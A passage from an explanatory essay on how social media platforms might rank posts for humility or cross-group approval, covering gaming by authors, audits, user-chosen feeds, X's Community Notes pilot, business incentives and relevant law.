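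Secrecy is also the least transparent option, because outsiders can't test a hidden classifier for bias against a dialect or a party, and honest authors can't learn what the platform rewards. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) note in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that a platform knows much more than any single author about what users value, and that this gap can lead authors to make worse choices about what to produce. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that publishing the measure could raise quality, though their argument is stronger for clickbait than for phrases that readers don't mind.

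Rotating the measure makes any one trick less useful. For example, a platform might reward sincere questions one month and fair summaries of opposing views the next. However, an author with a language model could add every known marker to every post. Authors whose reach fell also couldn't tell whether their writing had got worse or the measure had changed, and researchers would struggle to compare results over time. The platform could help both groups by publishing each measure after retiring it.

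Combining signals can work without secrecy. Suppose the platform adds delayed surveys and ratings from opposing groups, which let it cut the weight on markers from 0.2 to 0.1 and raise the weight on quality to 0.9. The author would then choose *q* = 0.09 and *m* = 0.20, and markers would supply only 20% of the score. Halving the weight on markers cuts their contribution to a quarter of what it was, because the author also uses half as many.

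The platform could publish the whole formula, although authors would find it harder to see why a particular post ranked low. Combining signals works best as a defence when they have different weaknesses. Three text classifiers that all respond to the same phrase offer little more protection than one. Dishonest raters can also manipulate the ratings.

Human reviewers can catch imitation that a classifier misses. Trained reviewers could read a random sample of promoted posts and penalise authors whose caveats are irrelevant or whose steelmen are weak. If audits were rare, the penalty would have to be large. In the marker model, using markers gains an author a net 0.04 points per post. If reviewers checked one post in a hundred and always recognised imitation, the penalty would have to exceed 4 points, about the combined score of 28 posts.

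Such a penalty would be harsh on sincere authors whom reviewers misjudge, and annotators often disagree about these qualities. Authors would need to know the reasons for a decision and have a way to appeal it. Publishing the reasons would make the system more transparent but would also show imitators what to fix. A milder option is to use the audits only to retrain the classifier. This spares individual authors the penalty but gives them less explanation when their scores change.

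A platform can also reward authors for how they behave over time, so that a poor post loses them future readers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) shows that many standard learning algorithms weaken this incentive because they give each new piece of evidence less influence as time passes. Authors then have less to gain from one more good post, and in the model their effort falls towards zero. With a typical learning schedule and production costs that rise with the square of effort, the upper limit on effort falls to a tenth when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold.

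Hu and colleagues keep authors' effort from declining by having the algorithm punish low-quality posts. This assumes the platform can recognise a post's quality after seeing it. If the platform has only a score based on the text, a long record of high scores may just show that an author has used the right phrases for years. A record of correct forecasts would be harder to fake, but few posts contain forecasts.

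A platform could publish the rule for such rewards and show authors their own records without revealing much that helps imitators. Making the records public would let outsiders check for favouritism, but it would also attach old mistakes to authors' names, which could discourage them from admitting new ones.

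## Who may set the objective, and why a platform would adopt it

Whoever sets a ranking objective influences what millions of authors write, as Facebook's 2018 update showed. Some critics think nobody should use that influence to favour humility or cross-group approval. Others like the aim but distrust whoever would pursue it. Companies also have commercial reasons not to change their rankings.

### Justified anger and unpopular causes

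Critics of civility norms argue that a feed rule demoting angry posts disadvantages people who have suffered an injustice, and who often have good reason to be angry, more than people who are content with things as they are. Martin Luther King made a similar complaint in 1963, after eight white clergymen called the civil rights demonstrations in Birmingham, Alabama, unwise and untimely. He answered from the city's jail that white moderates cared more about order than justice.

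Ranking by diverse approval could also hold back an unpopular cause. In a 1961 Gallup poll, 22% of Americans approved of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on interstate buses, and 61% disapproved.

Small groups are at a disadvantage even when nobody is hostile to them. Suppose wheelchair users make up 2% of each political camp, and all of them like a post about broken lifts, as do 40% of everyone else. Approval is then about 41% on both sides, and a post about gardens that 60% of people like will rank higher. Treating wheelchair users as a separate group, as Polis might, would let them push down posts they disliked. It still wouldn't move the post about lifts above the one about gardens, because the other groups' approval would also count.

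Defenders reply that every feed favours something. In the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022), Aviv Ovadya argues that even a chronological feed is a recommender that rewards whoever posts most. Unpopular causes therefore don't get a neutral hearing now. Advocates of bridging also say they don't want consensus, since opponents can trust each other and still disagree fiercely.

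This reply works better for some signals than for others. A furious post about a bank that cheated its customers could win approval from both left and right, but a classifier that penalises outrage would demote it. Neither signal would have helped the Freedom Riders much. A platform could exempt posts from accounts a user already follows, which would let a movement reach its supporters, but movements also need to persuade strangers.

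Left and right can also share a prejudice. A post that insulted a small minority might please both, and a rule based only on their approval would promote it. A platform would need separate limits on such posts, and somebody would have to set them.

### Humility and conviction

In *Is Intellectual Humility Compatible with Political Conviction?* (2024), the philosophers Hannon and Kidd think humility could be good for politics, but they describe three ways it might weaken people's commitment to a cause.

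Humble people are more willing to seek out opposing views and befriend people who hold them. But the political scientist Diana Mutz found that people with politically mixed networks, though more tolerant, take less part in politics. Humility might therefore improve discussion while reducing voting and campaigning.

Empathy is another route. Hannon and Kidd cite the philosopher Olivia Bailey, who argues that it is hard to take up someone's perspective without coming to see it as at least partly appropriate. A voter who really imagines an opponent's situation may move towards the opponent's view.

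The third argument is that humility should make many people less sure of their politics. If humble people match their confidence to their evidence, they should often be unsure about subjects such as health care or trade, where most citizens have little evidence. Partisans have another reason for doubt. In the United States, people's views on abortion, climate change, gun control and the minimum wage tend to come as a package, although the issues are logically separate. One side is unlikely to be reliably right about all of them, so anyone who holds a whole package should suspect that they hold some of those views out of loyalty.

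Hannon and Kidd don't claim that humility and conviction are incompatible, and they give some of the replies themselves. Mutz thinks people in mixed networks mostly keep quiet to avoid upsetting friends, so their views may be as strong as before. Someone can also understand why an opponent is angry without thinking the anger is right. Losing confidence isn't bad if the confidence was unjustified.

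The evidence on whether humble people hold weaker views is mixed. Hannon and Kidd cite studies in which people who were humbler about politics were also less certain and less committed. PsyPost's *People with strong political beliefs can still be intellectually humble, study finds* describes research that found a very weak negative relationship in a large sample and none in a smaller one with more detailed measures. These are correlations, so they can't show what would happen to people whose feed rewarded humility. In the trial of feedback before posting, people's comments scored as humbler, but their self-reported humility didn't change. If a feed had the same effect, it would make people's comments humbler without changing their convictions or making them humbler themselves.

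Political quietists, as Hannon and Kidd describe them, stay out of many debates because preparing properly would take too long. They may be among the humblest people on the platform and post almost nothing. A ranking can only promote people who post, so even a perfect humility classifier would choose among those who had already decided they had something to say.

### Who could choose

The company that runs a platform currently sets its objective. Users can leave if they dislike the result, but they can't easily take their followers with them. X now accepts suggestions for its ranking code from outside developers, which its engineers review, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). An outside developer could therefore propose a term that rewards bridging content, but X would decide whether to use it.

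Trust in a company can also depend on who runs it. Pew Research Center's *X testing new feature highlighting agreement* (2025) reports that partisan views on whether X is good for American democracy have flipped since 2021, a period that includes Elon Musk's purchase of the platform. A user who would have trusted the old management to define "bridging" might not trust the new management to do so, and vice versa.

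An outside board can advise the company, but it has limited influence over the objective if it answers only the company's questions. Meta asked its Oversight Board which countries should get community notes, and the board recommended factors to consider, including safeguards in countries with repressive governments. The board did not evaluate how well notes work in the United States.

If users choose the objective, they don't all have to trust one owner. They could pick from a menu of rankings, or the law could require platforms to let third parties do the ranking. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues have promoted third-party ranking, which is called middleware. Bluesky's custom feeds are a working example.

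Ovadya would personally like such control but thinks it leaves the main problem unsolved. Division affects people who didn't choose the feeds that encourage it. Politicians and journalists will keep writing divisive posts as long as enough people use feeds that reward such posts.

User choice can change what authors write, but only if most people choose the same kind of feed. Suppose an attack reaches 50% of people on an engagement feed and 5% on a bridging feed, while a careful explanation reaches 20% on either. If 40% of users choose the bridging feed, the attack still reaches 32% of everyone, so authors do better by attacking. The explanation reaches more people only when more than two thirds of users have switched. The platform's default matters a great deal, since many people never change their settings.

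Supporters of middleware concede, in a passage Ovadya quotes, that choice "might encourage a further splitting of the American polity", but they consider concentrated platform power more dangerous. Ovadya calls this a false choice, because a public body could take power from the company without handing every decision to individuals. Middleware still has an advantage when a classifier is biased, because users can switch to another feed provider, which they can't do if the whole platform uses that classifier.

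Ovadya proposes "platform democracy", in which the people affected decide together what recommenders should reward. One version is a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that hears from experts, deliberates and makes recommendations. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, his report for the Belfer Center, Ovadya gives the public the final say but argues that bridging should be the default. These commitments could conflict, because an assembly might prefer ranking by engagement or a chronological feed.

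A global platform would also have to decide whether to hold one assembly or one for each country, and whether the company must obey the result. Governments have more experience with public deliberation than platforms do. California has a deliberation programme, Engaged California, which a new law aims to make permanent. Harvard's page for the Belfer Center report describes the programme as the first state-run one of its kind in the country.

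Choosing the objective doesn't settle who supplies the daily judgements. Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a Community Note on one of the channel's X posts as unhelpful. The note had earned "helpful" status about three hours after someone proposed it, and lost it about a day after the appeal. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, but the researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another.

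Isabel Holmes of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, told Columbia Journalism Review that X should use a narrower group of contributors that it has vetted, and that moderation should be paid work. Vetting would make organised voting harder, but it would also let the company decide who counts as a fair judge, a power that diverse approval was supposed to spread among users.

### What a company could lose or gain

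The longer someone stays on a platform, the more advertising it can show them, as Tom's Guide pointed out when X changed its models in October 2026. Musk announced those changes alongside a chart of time users spent on X. If advertising revenue moved in proportion to time, a platform with $10 billion a year in advertising would lose $100 million for every 1% drop in time spent. Stray and colleagues found that active time rose on X but fell on Facebook and Reddit, so a company can't assume that bridging wouldn't reduce its revenue.

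Ovadya expects that abandoning engagement-based ranking might hurt some companies' business metrics, at least at first, especially if their rivals keep rewarding sensational posts. Each company might prefer that all of them rank for bridging, but none would want to switch first.

The risk of political attack also deters platforms. Meta dropped its American fact-checkers in January 2025, arguing that they were too politically biased, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). A humility classifier would invite the same accusation once it scored one party's posts lower than the other's. Diverse approval is easier to defend, because the company can say that users on both sides made the judgements.

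The cost of running models depends on which signal the platform uses. If a language model could score a post for a hundredth of a cent, a platform with 500 million posts a day would pay $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. X already has Grok check posts for spam. Reranking each user's feed separately would cost far more. Matrix factorisation would cost much less, but it needs people to rate the posts.

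A company might still gain from bridging. Ovadya argues that if divisive content no longer attracted attention, people would produce less of it, and platforms would spend less on moderation and face less government pressure. Less hostile feeds might also keep users who would otherwise leave, though none of the field experiments lasted long enough to test this well. Meta's use of survey predictions shows that companies will adopt signals other than engagement when doing so brings users back.

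Advertisers give a platform less reason to promote nuanced posts than it might seem. In November 2023 IBM, Apple and Disney paused their advertising on X amid a controversy about antisemitism. Brands care about some of the posts near their adverts, but that doesn't mean they would pay more for nuance. They could also ask a platform to keep their adverts away from politics, which would cost the platform less than changing the feed.

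X's recent changes show that a company can try to reduce hostility without bridging. In July 2026 it introduced the friends' boost that Nikita Bier later credited with reducing ragebait. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reports that Bier said at the time that missing data about which users follow each other had made the reply section feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". The boost may well make X more pleasant by showing people more of those they already know, but if friends tend to share political views, it would also reduce contact between opposing groups.

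Mick found two other measures in the code. One keeps posts that X labels as insults aimed at people out of the For You feeds of users who don't follow the author. The other, which X calls "negativity", would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it had more than 7 reposts per 100 likes or far more link clicks than usual. X had built this second measure but not switched it on by early December 2026. It would be a crude proxy for negativity, since people also repost flood warnings and useful explanations without liking them.

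### X's trial with ordinary posts

In June 2025, X began a pilot that applied the signal behind Community Notes to ordinary posts. It selected a small number of American Community Notes contributors, some because their past ratings showed a range of viewpoints and the rest at random. When early likes suggested that a post might appeal across viewpoints, these contributors saw a callout inviting them to rate it and say why they liked or disliked it.

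According to Axios, the possible reasons included that the post was funny and that it helped unify people on a polarizing subject. This could help X separate political agreement from shared amusement. However, using early likes to choose the posts probably left out some that people would have approved of only after thinking about them.

Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told Axios that the company's data showed "quite a lot of agreement, even on controversial issues". He hoped the pilot would build momentum behind widely shared opinions and said it had "potential to change the world". X planned to use the ratings to develop an open-source algorithm for finding such posts and eventually open the feature to everyone.

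According to Social Media Today, X said the pilot's ratings wouldn't affect a post's reach, but that in future they "could help spotlight posts that are liked by people who normally disagree".

In a second stage, which began on 24 July 2025, posts with sufficiently positive ratings got a callout saying that people with different perspectives seemed to like them. CCStartup, which carried a Mashable story about the change, quotes X's announcement that only people in the pilot would see the callouts. The Express Tribune's *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts* (2025) quotes X describing the participants as a "small, random group" of contributors.

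X doesn't appear to have announced a wider launch or an end to the pilot. Its next prominent Community Notes test returned to fact-checking. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which an AI system drafts a note when users request one and revises it based on contributors' ratings and suggestions (Roboin, *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes*, 2026).

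The ranking code is the best indication that the bridging signal never reached the main feed. According to Mick, X's formula had 31 scores by December 2026. Mick's long list of what the system rewards and penalises includes nothing about approval from people who usually disagree. The private systems that Business Standard identifies check for rule-breaking, so they are unlikely to include a bridging score.

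Community Notes and its imitators on other platforms are still the main deployed use of diverse approval, which they use to choose the notes attached to posts. Facebook came closer to a bridging feed when it experimented with ranking comments by diverse engagement.

### What the law requires

No major law requires a platform to rank for humility or bridging. The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to regulating the objective. It requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to civic discourse and elections. The Act lists changes to a recommender among the possible remedies, so a company could offer bridging as a way to comply, but it could also choose another remedy.

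The European Commission can investigate whether a company has done enough. In January 2026 it extended its investigation of X to cover the risks from X's recommender, including the move to a system based on Grok.

The Act also requires these large platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep such a feed once they had chosen it, instead of returning them to the profiled one. A platform can meet the Act's requirement with a chronological feed, which in Ovadya's view rewards frequent posters and doesn't promote bridging.

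Britain's Online Safety Act concentrates on illegal content and children. Since July 2025, the regulator Ofcom has used its codes to tell services with risky recommenders to keep harmful material out of children's feeds. The Act also provides for the largest services to give adults tools for seeing less of certain legal content, such as posts that encourage self-harm or incite hatred. It doesn't define a good political argument or require platforms to promote one.

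American states have also concentrated on children. In 2024, California and New York passed laws that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand, but said individual platforms could still argue that their own algorithms are protected speech.

The First Amendment limits a state's power to require bridging for adults. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Texas and Florida that restricted how platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards. A state can't override those choices merely because it wants a better balance of views.

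The Court left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to how users behave. A ranking based purely on engagement might therefore have less protection than one a company designed to promote thoughtful argument. But a law replacing the first with the second would still dictate which speech a private company favours. Supporters could argue that ranking by diverse approval is neutral because it depends on patterns of ratings and ignores the post's content. Opponents could answer that the state chose it to promote some kinds of political speech over others, and no court has settled the question.

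Disclosure rules are less intrusive, but they also face legal limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A requirement to offer users a choice of feeds might have a better chance in court than a compulsory bridging feed, but it would not address Ovadya's objection to user choice.
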